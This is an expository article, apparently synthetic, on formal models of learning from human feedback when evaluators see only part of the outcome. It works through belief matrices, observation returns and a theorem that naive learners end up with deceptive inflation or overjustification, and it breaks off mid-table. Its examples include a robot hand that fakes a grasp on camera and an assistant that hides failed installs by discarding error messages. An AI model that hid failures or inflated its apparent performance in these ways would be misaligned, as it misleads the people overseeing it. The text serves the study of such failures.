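# Formal models of learning from feedback when evaluators see only part of the outcome

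## What comparisons reveal when the evaluator sees everything

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down its goal as a formula. People called evaluators compare samples of the system's behavior, one algorithm fits a numerical reward to their choices, and another trains the system to maximize that reward. Developers have fine-tuned chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with this method or variants of it. However, evaluators can judge only what they observe. In 2017 the AI company OpenAI, working with DeepMind, used the method on a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball on the evaluators' screens. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case and the fix, which was to draw thick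 white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

DeepMind (2020) later used the same hand to illustrate how human feedback itself can make a learned reward inaccurate. To say precisely what the feedback lacked, it helps to know how much a learner could infer from comparisons if evaluators saw everything. The answer is reassuring, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### States, returns and policies

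The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the system, or agent, picks an *action*. The state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Running a policy for one episode, from start to finish, produces a *state sequence* s = (s₀, s₁, …, s_T), which is everything that happened.

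A *reward* function R assigns a number to each state. The *return* of a state sequence adds these numbers up, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

Chance usually plays a part, so one policy can produce many different sequences. The true quality of a policy π is J(π), its average return when each sequence is weighted by its probability under π. An optimal policy is one with the highest J. These definitions come from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the main source for the theory of evaluators with a limited view.

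A toy version of the robot hand needs three states: apart from the ball, hovering in front of it, and holding it. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 4, γ is 0.5, and every episode starts with the hand apart from the ball and lasts one step. An episode that ends in hovering has return 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and one that ends in holding has return 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The hand can either hover, which always works, or try to grasp, which succeeds three times in four and otherwise leaves it hovering. J is then 1 for hovering and 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 for trying to grasp, so trying to grasp is the optimal policy.

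### How evaluators choose

In RLHF, the learner receives an evaluator's choices instead of the reward function R. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Three processes ran in parallel: the policy acted and trained on the current reward estimate, pairs of clips of its behavior went to the evaluators, and the neural network that estimated the reward was refitted to all the answers so far. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

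Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The standard one is the Boltzmann rule, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. An evaluator who compares state sequences s and s′ prefers s with probability

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two sequences have equal returns, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. The larger the gap, the more reliably the evaluator picks the better one, and a larger value of the positive number β makes the choice more reliable for any given gap. In the toy example the returns differ by 2, so the evaluator prefers the successful grasp about 73% of the time with β = 0.5, about 88% with β = 1, and almost always with β = 3. Christiano and colleagues, whose version has no β and no discounting, compare the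 rule to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points estimates how likely one is to beat the other. The learner searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

The rule belongs to a larger family. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons, demonstrations and even switching a robot off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, according to a reward function. Comparisons are the simplest of these to analyze.

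### Running the rule backwards

Suppose that the evaluator follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, that the learner knows β, and that comparisons are unlimited. The learner sees every pair of sequences compared often enough to estimate each choice probability p to any accuracy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what the learner can and cannot infer.

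The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so it has an inverse, σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Applying the inverse to both sides of the choice rule gives

G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)).

Each choice probability therefore yields the difference between two returns. If every other sequence is compared with any one reference sequence u, each return equals G(u) plus a known number. Only G(u) is unknown, so the comparisons determine the whole return function up to an additive constant, c.

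The constant c does not change the ranking of policies, so the optimal policies stay the same. A learner that uses G + c instead of G assigns every policy the value J(π) + c, because the probabilities of a policy's sequences add up to 1. In the toy example, the learner can infer from a choice frequency of 88% that the two returns differ by 2. It cannot tell whether they are 1 and 3 or 101 and 103, but in both cases the average return for grasping is 1.5 higher than for hovering.

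The argument needs the evaluator to make mistakes. An evaluator who always picks the sequence with the higher return reveals only the order of the returns, not the size of the gaps between them. When chance plays a part, the order can be too little to determine which policy is better. Suppose three sequences have returns 0, 1 and 3, and one policy always produces the middle sequence while another produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The second policy is better, with an expected return of 1.5 against 1. If the best sequence instead has a return of 1.5, the second policy's expected return falls to 0.75 and it becomes the worse choice, although the order of the sequences has not changed. A Boltzmann evaluator would reveal the difference between these two cases through how often they err. Skalse and colleagues therefore rank noiseless comparisons as less informative, and they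 stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Real evaluators do not follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the human answers at random in 10% of cases, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. With β = 1, such an evaluator would prefer the better of two sequences about 95% of the time when their returns differ by 10, but a learner that inverted the plain sigmoid would estimate the difference as 2.9. An evaluator who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot be following the Boltzmann rule for any G. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the usual fitting procedure then converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest on average to the evaluator's (in Kullback–Leibler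 divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between probability distributions). Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this average, so when the rule is wrong, the learned reward depends partly on which pairs are compared.

The requirement of unlimited data on every pair can be relaxed because differences add up. If the learner knows the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, it knows the gap between A and C. For finite data, *ResponseRank* (2025) requires the graph of comparisons to be strongly connected, which means that if an arrow is drawn from the loser to the winner of each comparison, a path along the arrows leads from any item to any other. If the items fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, each group has its own unknown constant, and the learner cannot tell which group is better.

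### Why the reward itself may stay undetermined

The result concerns returns. It does not follow that the learner knows the reward of each state, and often it cannot. Here are the toy rewards again, next to a second set:

| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for apart | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for hovering | 0 | 2 |
| Reward for holding | 4 | 6 |
| Return of an episode that ends in hovering | 1 | 1 |
| Return of an episode that ends in holding | 3 | 3 |

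R′ subtracts 1 from the reward at the starting state and adds 2 one step later, which the discount halves to 1. Both episodes keep their returns, so comparing them cannot distinguish R from R′. Every episode receives the 2, so finding it beside "hovering" in a learned reward is no reason for alarm.

This is an instance of *potential shaping*, which assigns every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted additions sum to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because every other potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next with the same discount. The first term vanishes if the potential is zero once the episode is over, or if a discounted episode goes on forever. That leaves −Φ(first state), which no policy can affect because policies don't determine where an episode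 starts. In the table, Φ is 0 for apart, −2 for hovering and for holding, and 0 after the end. If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same constant, which comparisons of whole episodes cannot detect.

The cancellation matters because careless additions to a reward change behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the bonus on each lap. With a potential that rises towards the goal, and no discounting, riding away loses exactly the reward that riding closer gained, so a full circle adds nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that additions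 of this form never change which policies are optimal, and that any other addition may do so unless one knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the second result to cases where one has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment moves from state to state.

What evaluators compare determines how much of the reward stays hidden. Skalse and colleagues show that if evaluators could compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, their choices would determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons in practice are more limited. Christiano and colleagues had evaluators compare clips of equal length, so adding the same amount to the reward of every step would not change any choice, and they normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero.

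The leftover freedom in the reward is guaranteed to be harmless only in the environment where the evaluators made their comparisons. Skalse and colleagues note that comparisons put no constraint on the reward for steps that no episode can reach. Suppose a later version of the toy hand can also wait, which keeps it apart from the ball for the second step. Under R, waiting has return 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is higher than hovering's return of 1. Under R′, waiting has return 0, which is lower than hovering's. The two rewards agreed on everything that was possible before, but they disagree on the new option. As long as the environment stays the same, only the reward is left undetermined, and the returns, J and the optimal policy are settled. Lang and colleagues contrast this with a worse ambiguity, in the return function itself, which can appear when evaluators see only part of what happened.

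### The assumption about what the evaluator sees

The proof assumes an idealized setting in which there is one evaluator with one fixed reward function, data are unlimited, and choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Lang and colleagues keep all of these assumptions. They grant that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, but they consider Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those that arise under it.

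The models discussed from here on drop the assumption of full observation, which is that the evaluator sees everything the agent did and everything that came of it. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is built into the formula. The sigmoid takes G(s), the return of what actually happened, and an evaluator can respond to G(s) only after seeing the full state sequence. The people who judged the robot hand saw a flat image in which hovering and holding looked alike, so their choices followed what they believed had happened. Lang and colleagues record such beliefs in a belief matrix. A learner that inverts the sigmoid as before will train a policy to maximize how good it looks on average, which they call J_obs, instead of J.

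## Writing down what the evaluator sees and believes

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator's limited view with an *observation kernel*, which describes what the evaluator sees, and a *belief matrix*, which describes what the evaluator concludes from it. Together they let us calculate what is inferred by a *naive learner*, which wrongly assumes the evaluator saw the full state sequence.

### The observation kernel and the belief matrix

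The observation kernel P_O gives the probability P_O(o | s) that the evaluator observes o when the environment is in state s. Each observation depends only on the current state, so the probability of an observation sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Observations are *deterministic* if a given state always produces the same observation. Each state sequence s then leads to exactly one observation sequence, O(s). Deterministic observations can still be ambiguous. For example, a reliable camera can show the same image whether the robot hand is hovering or holding the ball.

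The belief matrix B has a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence. The entry B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to s after seeing o. The only requirement is that each row sums to 1, so the evaluator may be well informed, gullible or paranoid. If the evaluator sees everything and understands it, B is the identity matrix, with a 1 in each row for the state sequence that happened and a 0 everywhere else.

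A simplified version of an example from Lang and colleagues shows how this works. A software assistant has installed a graphics driver, and it may now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log file. Whenever the assistant makes the attempt, it adds a suffix to the command that discards error messages, so a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt at all. The driver is worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt costs 5, and hiding the failure costs another 1. An evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped the attempt and that it hid a failure:

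| | CUDA installed | Attempt skipped | Attempt failed, error hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a log with a success message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief after a log that is silent about CUDA | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True return, G | 11 | 1 | −5 |

The first two rows are B. Multiplying B by G weights each return by its probability and adds up the results:

- success message: 1 × 11 + 0 × 1 + 0 × (−5) = 11
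- silent log: 0 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2

The result, written (B·G)(o), is the return that the evaluator expects after seeing o. Lang and colleagues put it into the Boltzmann rule in place of the true return:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

With β = 0.1, the evaluator prefers the log with the success message about 79% of the time. A skipped attempt and a hidden failure produce identical logs, so the evaluator picks each half the time, even though their true returns differ by 6.

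The model now contains two reasons why an evaluator might choose the worse episode. In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan asks Emmons, one of the co-authors, why the model needs both. Emmons answers that partial observation determines which facts the evaluator takes into account, while Boltzmann noise reveals how much the evaluator cares about those facts.

### Where a belief might come from

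Lang and colleagues' main results hold for any belief matrix, but they also describe how a perfectly rational evaluator would arrive at one. This evaluator knows how episodes start, how actions change the state, and how states produce observations. The evaluator also needs a *prior over policies*, which is a probability for each way the system might behave. After each new observation, the evaluator multiplies the probability of each combination of policy and state history by the probability that the policy would lead to the new state and the probability that the new state would produce the observation. The evaluator then rescales the results to sum to 1. At the end of the episode, the evaluator sums over the policies to get a probability for each state sequence.

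The prior matters because the same log can mean different things under different policies. Suppose that an attempt to install CUDA succeeds one time in ten, and that the evaluator thinks the assistant makes the attempt with probability q. The probability of a silent log caused by a hidden failure is then 0.9q, and the probability of one caused by a skipped attempt is 1 − q. These are equal when q is 10/19, or about 53%, so the even split in the table is correct only for that value. It overestimates the chance of a hidden failure if the assistant tries less often, and underestimates it if the assistant tries more often.

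### What a naive learner infers

Suppose that observations are deterministic and comparisons are unlimited. The naive learner knows which state sequences s and s′ lie behind each comparison, and it observes how often the evaluator prefers s. The true frequency is

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β((B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′)))).

The learner, however, assumes that some return function G̃ produced the choices directly:

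P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′))).

Both expressions describe the same frequency, so inverting the sigmoid shows that the differences inside the brackets must be equal:

G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = (B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′)).

With s′ as a fixed reference sequence, this leaves G̃(s) = (B·G)(O(s)) + c. Lang and colleagues call the first term the *observation return*, G_obs(s), which is the return the evaluator expects given what they saw of s. In the example, G_obs is 11 for a successful installation and −2 for both a skipped attempt and a hidden failure.

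The learner then trains a policy to maximize the average of G̃. As with full observation, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so the result is the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's episodes. Always skipping the attempt has a J_obs of −2, while always attempting has 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.7, so the naive learner trains the assistant to attempt the installation. This is the wrong choice, because the true values are J = 1 for skipping and 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.4 for attempting. Lang and colleagues classify such failures as deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

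The derivation fails when observations are random. The learner knows the state sequences but not which observations the evaluator received, so the frequencies it sees are averages of several sigmoid values, and the logarithm of an average is generally not the average of the logarithms. Suppose a fault deletes half of all success messages and the evaluator doesn't know this. A successful installation then has an average observation return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, which is 6.5 more than a skipped attempt. With β = 0.1, the learner infers a difference of 5.9. With β = 1, it infers only 1.1, because the evaluator picks the successful installation almost every time the message appears and chooses at random otherwise, so it picks the installation about 75% of the time. G_obs and J_obs can still be defined as averages over the possible observations, but they no longer describe exactly what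 the learner optimizes.

The derivation also assumes the learner can assign any return to any state sequence. A learner that must build returns from one reward per state may be unable to represent G_obs. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so a trusting evaluator gives the assistant partial credit for doing nothing after Python is installed, but no such credit for doing nothing from the start. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish these cases. Raising the reward for having Python doesn't help, because it would also raise the return of episodes in which the NumPy installation visibly fails.

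Lang and colleagues' simulated learner used one reward per state. In the full CUDA example, where such rewards can reproduce G_obs, the learned policies matched the theory in every setting. In the NumPy example, they differed from the theory in four settings, possibly because the learner was limited to one reward per state.

### Why direct preference optimization inherits the result

Some developers train language models on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The best-known method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It has the same goal as RLHF for language models, which is a high average reward r(x, y) for answers y to prompts x, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

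π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this formula as the key idea of the method. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two of them. One can therefore write the Boltzmann rule in terms of the policy and adjust the policy until it predicts the evaluators' choices. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this method can represent any reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

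A model trained with DPO contains an implicit reward that fits the comparisons. If evaluators judge answers by appearance, the implicit reward measures appearance. Lang and colleagues reach this conclusion through a theorem about a more general method. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, extend the approach to tasks with many steps and show that DPO is the one-step case. They prove that their method converges to the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the comparisons, where the fit includes a term that keeps the reward from growing without limit. Their proof covers problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. Their method learns a reward for each step, so it has the same difficulty representing G_obs as any other learner that adds up rewards. DPO avoids this difficulty by rewarding each answer as a whole.

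Because of the penalty, DPO does not simply maximize J_obs. Suppose answer A looks better than answer B by 2, and β and λ are both 1. Training then multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4, even if B is in fact the better answer. A larger λ makes the shift smaller but doesn't change its direction.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

It would be natural to blame the hidden information for all this, but Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons as a perfect Bayesian. Write P^π(s) for the probability of s under the policy π, and B^π for the beliefs of an evaluator who knows π. Then

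J_obs(π) = Σ_s P^π(s) Σ_o P(o | s) Σ_s′ B^π(s′ | o) G(s′).

For any one observation sequence o, adding up P^π(s)P(o | s) over all s gives P^π(o), the probability that the policy produces o. Bayes' rule then allows the replacement

P^π(o) B^π(s′ | o) = P^π(s′) P(o | s′).

Summing the right-hand side over all o gives P^π(s′), because the probabilities of the possible observations sum to 1. This leaves the sum of P^π(s′)G(s′) over all s′, which is J(π). The proof also works for random observations, and for an evaluator who sees nothing, since someone who knows the policy can calculate its average return without watching.

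The log example shows what changes when beliefs stay fixed:

| Policy | J | J_obs with the even split | J_obs if beliefs fit the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always skip | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Attempt in 10 of 19 episodes | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Always attempt | −3.4 | −0.7 | −3.4 |

In the middle row, the even split is the correct belief. The evaluator still misjudges individual episodes, rating skipped attempts 3 too low and hidden failures 3 too high, but the errors cancel on average. Training from this policy shifts it towards always attempting, which raises J_obs to −0.7 but lowers J to −3.4. The harm arises because the evaluator's beliefs do not update as the policy changes.

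Asking the evaluators again after training would not be enough. Suppose they learn that the assistant now always makes the attempt, and correctly conclude that every silent log hides a failure. They now value the silent log at −5. A learner that uses their new comparisons calculates −5 for skipping and −3.4 for attempting, so it keeps attempting. The evaluators judge the current policy correctly on average, but if the assistant did skip an attempt, they would take it for a hidden failure. No fixed belief about the silent log solves this, because any such belief values the log between −5 and 1, and attempting produces either the same log or one that looks better. To make J_obs equal J for every policy, the beliefs would have to change with each candidate policy, and a fixed set of comparisons cannot reflect those changes.

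This helps reconcile two remarks Emmons makes in the interview. He tells Filan that perfectly accurate beliefs would remove the problem, but also that evaluators who reason perfectly can still lack the evidence to give good feedback. Filan describes the difficulty as finding an equilibrium in which the evaluator's beliefs shape the policy that training produces, and that policy matches the beliefs. Emmons says that he and his co-authors also thought about "strategically choosing B", which means choosing how evaluators interpret observations so that training produces better behavior. This can work in some environments, but the log example shows that it doesn't always.

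### Choices in setting up the model

Anyone who applies the model to a real system has to decide what counts as a state. The states need to include everything that affects the return, so if two episodes with the same state sequence could deserve different returns, the states leave something out. In Lang and colleagues' full CUDA example, the evaluator minds a hidden failure more than a reported one, so these are separate states. Such detail enlarges the belief matrix B, which needs a column for every possible state sequence. That example has only seven states and four time points per episode, and its matrix already has five rows and eight columns. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire state sequences, and model beliefs about features of an episode instead. They also define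 the return directly on sequences of states and actions, so it need not be a sum of rewards.

The belief matrix B should reflect what evaluators understand as well as what is on their screens. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where an evaluator may be able to read every line and still not know whether the proof is correct. Emmons makes a similar point about chess, where a program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect has information the opponent lacks. One way to check what evaluators understand is to show them episodes whose outcomes are known and ask what happened. If they are often wrong, B is not the identity matrix, even if nothing was hidden.

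It also matters whose beliefs the matrix contains. Lang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a single evaluator when a written specification guides the choices. But people who share a specification may still interpret the same log differently, and pooling their answers averages sigmoid values, as random observations do. Suppose half the evaluators are sure a silent log means a skipped attempt and the other half are sure it means a hidden failure. Their average expected return is still −2, but with β = 1 a naive learner infers a gap of 10.7 between the two logs instead of 13. So it helps to check how much evaluators disagree about what happened before fitting one matrix to all of them.

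The assumption that evaluators choose by expected return is also open to doubt, since people may go by the most likely explanation instead. But Lang and colleagues give an example in which no choice rule can make the learner prefer the best option to both of the others. The options are a, b and c, and outcomes b and c look identical. Option c is the best, but it occasionally leads to outcome a. Whatever rule the evaluator follows, the learner has to give outcomes b and c the same reward. If this reward is higher than the reward for a, the learner prefers option b, because it never leads to a. If it is lower, the learner prefers option a.

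Finally, Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state and not directly on the agent's actions. This leaves out systems that report on their own work, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. If the agent can change what the evaluator sees without changing the state, one remedy is to make the report part of the state, as the CUDA example does by treating a hidden error as a separate state. The belief matrix must then also specify how much the evaluator trusts each possible report.

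## Why optimizing appearances produces deceptive inflation or overjustification

A policy can come to look better by doing better work, by making the evaluator overrate its work more, or by making the evaluator underrate its work less. If one policy looks better than another but is actually worse, at least one of the last two must be the reason. Lang and colleagues proved that, apart from ties, a naive learner that ends up with the wrong policy must commit at least one of two corresponding failures, which they call *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*.

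### Overestimation and underestimation

The *overestimation error* of a state sequence s is the amount by which its observation return exceeds its true return. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any one sequence, at least one of these is zero. For a policy π, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages over its episodes. Both averages can be positive, because some episodes may look better than they are and others worse.

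In the toy robot hand example, hovering in front of the ball has a return of 1 and holding it has a return of 3, but the two look the same on the screen. If the evaluator always assumes the hand is holding the ball, G_obs is 3 for both, so hovering has an overestimation error of 2. If the evaluator always assumes the hand is hovering, G_obs is 1 for both, so holding has an underestimation error of 2.

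A policy can raise or lower either average, which makes four kinds of behavior. In the interview with Filan, Emmons illustrates two of them with himself as a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. He could sweep the dirt under the couch. Or he could go out of his way to carry the broom through the living room, so that his parents see him at work. The middle two rows of this table extend his example:

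| Behavior | Example | Accuracy of the evaluator's estimates | J_obs − J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising E⁺ | Sweeping dirt under the couch | Falls | Rises |
| Lowering E⁺ | Pointing out dirt that the parents missed | Rises | Falls |
| Raising E⁻ | Cleaning a room and letting the parents think it is still dirty | Falls | Falls |
| Lowering E⁻ | Carrying the broom past the parents | Rises | Rises |

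Lang and colleagues describe increasing an evaluator's overestimation or underestimation error as misleading, and decreasing either as informing. A learner optimized to look good benefits from increasing overestimation, by misleading people who would otherwise see its faults, and from decreasing underestimation, by informing people who would otherwise miss its merits.

### The two failures

Both definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

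- π shows *deceptive inflation* if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- π shows *overjustification* if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Informing people is usually welcome, so Lang and colleagues call it overjustification only when it comes with a lower true return. Their example is a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but be a worse use of the time. The term comes from the overjustification effect in psychology, in which people come to depend on an external reward to keep working at a task.

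Filan sees a resemblance to costly signaling in economics, where people give something up to demonstrate a virtue they really have. Emmons replies that in overjustification the human bears the loss, since the agent's own objective, J_obs, goes up. Filan adds that someone who worries about what an AI system is doing, and who has to design the next version, might gladly give up some performance to stay well informed. The definition of overjustification leaves out this benefit unless the return G includes the value of keeping the overseer informed.

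The same environment can produce either failure, as another example from Lang and colleagues shows. Each episode starts in state a or state b, which look the same, and ends in state c, which the evaluator can recognize. From b, the agent always goes straight to c. From a, it can go straight to c or pass through b on the way. If it passes through b, the evaluator sees two ambiguous steps instead of one and can tell that the episode started in a. If it goes straight to c, the evaluator cannot tell where it started, and let us say that they consider a and b equally likely. Suppose that c has a reward of 0 and the discount factor is 0.5. The returns of an episode that starts in a are then:

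| | Rewards: a = −10, b = 2 | Rewards: a = 10, b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to c, true return | −10 | 10 |
| Straight to c, observation return | −4 | 4 |
| Through b, true return | −9 | 9 |
| Through b, observation return | −9 | 9 |

When a is the bad place to start, the naive learner goes straight to c. This looks 5 better than passing through b but is 1 worse, and the overestimation error rises from 0 to 6, which is deceptive inflation. When a is the good place to start, the naive learner passes through b. This looks 5 better than going straight to c but is 1 worse, and the underestimation error falls from 6 to 0, which is overjustification. The learner has no control over where the episode starts, so it is hiding bad luck in the first case and accepting a worse outcome to reveal good luck in the second.

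### The theorem and its proof

Suppose observations are deterministic, so the naive learner maximizes J_obs. Let π* be a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be one that maximizes J_obs but not J. Then, relative to π*, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof begins with a single state sequence. If G_obs is above G, then E⁺ equals the difference and E⁻ is zero. If G_obs is below G, then E⁺ is zero and E⁻ equals the size of the shortfall. If they are equal, both errors are zero. In every case,

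E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).

Averaging both sides over the episodes of any policy π gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Now compare the two policies. By assumption, π_obs looks strictly better than π* and is strictly worse, so the apparent gain and the true loss are both positive:

[J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)] > 0.

Grouping the terms by policy and replacing each J_obs − J with E⁺ − E⁻ gives

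[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

The rise in E⁺ and the fall in E⁻ have a positive sum, so at least one of them is positive. If E⁺ has risen, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If E⁻ has fallen, π_obs shows overjustification, because its J is also lower.

The rise in E⁺ plus the fall in E⁻ equals the apparent gain plus the true loss (6 = 5 + 1 in the example above). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state this as an inequality: J_obs − J is higher for the policy that looks best than for the best policy, by at least the true loss. The rise in E⁺ or the fall in E⁻ must therefore be at least half as large as the loss. Li and colleagues use this gap to calculate how heavily a monitor must penalize deception to remove the incentive for it.

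Lang and colleagues' lemma applies to any two policies, optimal or not, provided that one looks better than the other but is worse. This makes the result more useful, because real training usually stops short of an optimum. For example, one can apply the lemma to two versions of a system saved at different points in training. The lemma also doesn't require deterministic observations, which are needed only to show that the naive learner maximizes J_obs.

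The lemma also helps answer Filan's question to Emmons about whether the theorem would still hold with a different reference policy. Emmons believes it would not. He is right if any reference is allowed, because the learner's policy may look better than a poor reference simply by being better. The conclusion does hold, however, for every reference that is better than the learner's policy but looks worse.

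### When two policies look equally good

The proof needs π_obs to look strictly better. Suppose the evaluator always takes hovering for holding, and recall that the toy hand's attempts to grasp succeed three times in four and otherwise leave it hovering. Both policies then look perfect:

| Policy | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hover | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

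A learner that settles on hovering loses 1.5 in true return, and the overestimation error rises by the same amount. This is neither deceptive inflation, since J_obs hasn't risen, nor overjustification, since E⁻ hasn't fallen. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that π* not have the highest possible J_obs. An appendix to the paper restates the theorem without this requirement, and the hovering hand is a counterexample to that version.

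Partial observation makes ties likely because outcomes that look the same get the same rating. Here the tie gives the learner no incentive to choose hovering over grasping, or grasping over hovering. Suppose that a failed grasp instead leaves the hand visibly apart from the ball, for a return of 1.5. Trying to grasp now has a J and a J_obs of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 2.625, while hovering still looks like 3. The naive learner therefore hovers, because hovering never visibly fails, and this time the result is deceptive inflation.

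### Evaluators who follow some other rule

The derivation of J_obs assumes that evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule, which real evaluators do not. But the three-action example from Lang and colleagues, sketched earlier, shows that in some environments no rule for choosing between observations can steer the learner to the best policy. The example assumes only that the evaluator always picks one of the two options, so that P(o ≻ o′) + P(o′ ≻ o) = 1.

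Outcomes b and c look identical, and the best action, c, occasionally leads to outcome a. Suppose this happens 10% of the time and the true returns of outcomes a, b and c are 0, 5 and 10. Action c then has an average return of 9.

If the learner assigns a return of x to the shared appearance of b and c, and a return of y to outcome a, it values action a at y, action b at x, and action c at 0.9x + 0.1y. The value of action c is a weighted average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. If x and y are equal, all three actions tie, and the learner could choose c only by breaking the tie arbitrarily.

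Evaluators still have some influence in this example. If they prefer the shared appearance of b and c to that of a, the learner picks b, which is worth 5, instead of a, which is worth 0. But they can't make the learner prefer c.

The lemma doesn't depend on the Boltzmann rule, because its arithmetic works for any function H in place of G_obs, including the return a learner infers from inconsistent people. But H − G is then an error in the learned return, which may not match any error in a person's beliefs. Comparisons also determine H only up to an additive constant, and adding a large enough constant turns every underestimate into an overestimate. So the distinction between deceptive inflation and overjustification is meaningful only if G_obs is the return the evaluator expects.

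### Misleading policies can be good, and informative ones bad

The theorem does not determine which failure will occur, and it sets no upper limit on the loss. Nor does it imply that every misleading policy is a bad one. Lang and colleagues demonstrate this with four actions, a, b, c and d, which normally lead to outcomes of the same name. Outcomes a and b look identical, and so do c and d. The evaluator considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely, and so expects the average of their returns. In each case, one action sometimes goes wrong. With numbers filled in, their four cases look like this:

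| Returns of a, b, c, d | What can go wrong | Naive learner's choice | J_obs of the choice | J of the choice | Best action and its J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −20, 4, 2 | Action d leads to b 10% of the time | c | 3 | 4 | a, 10 |
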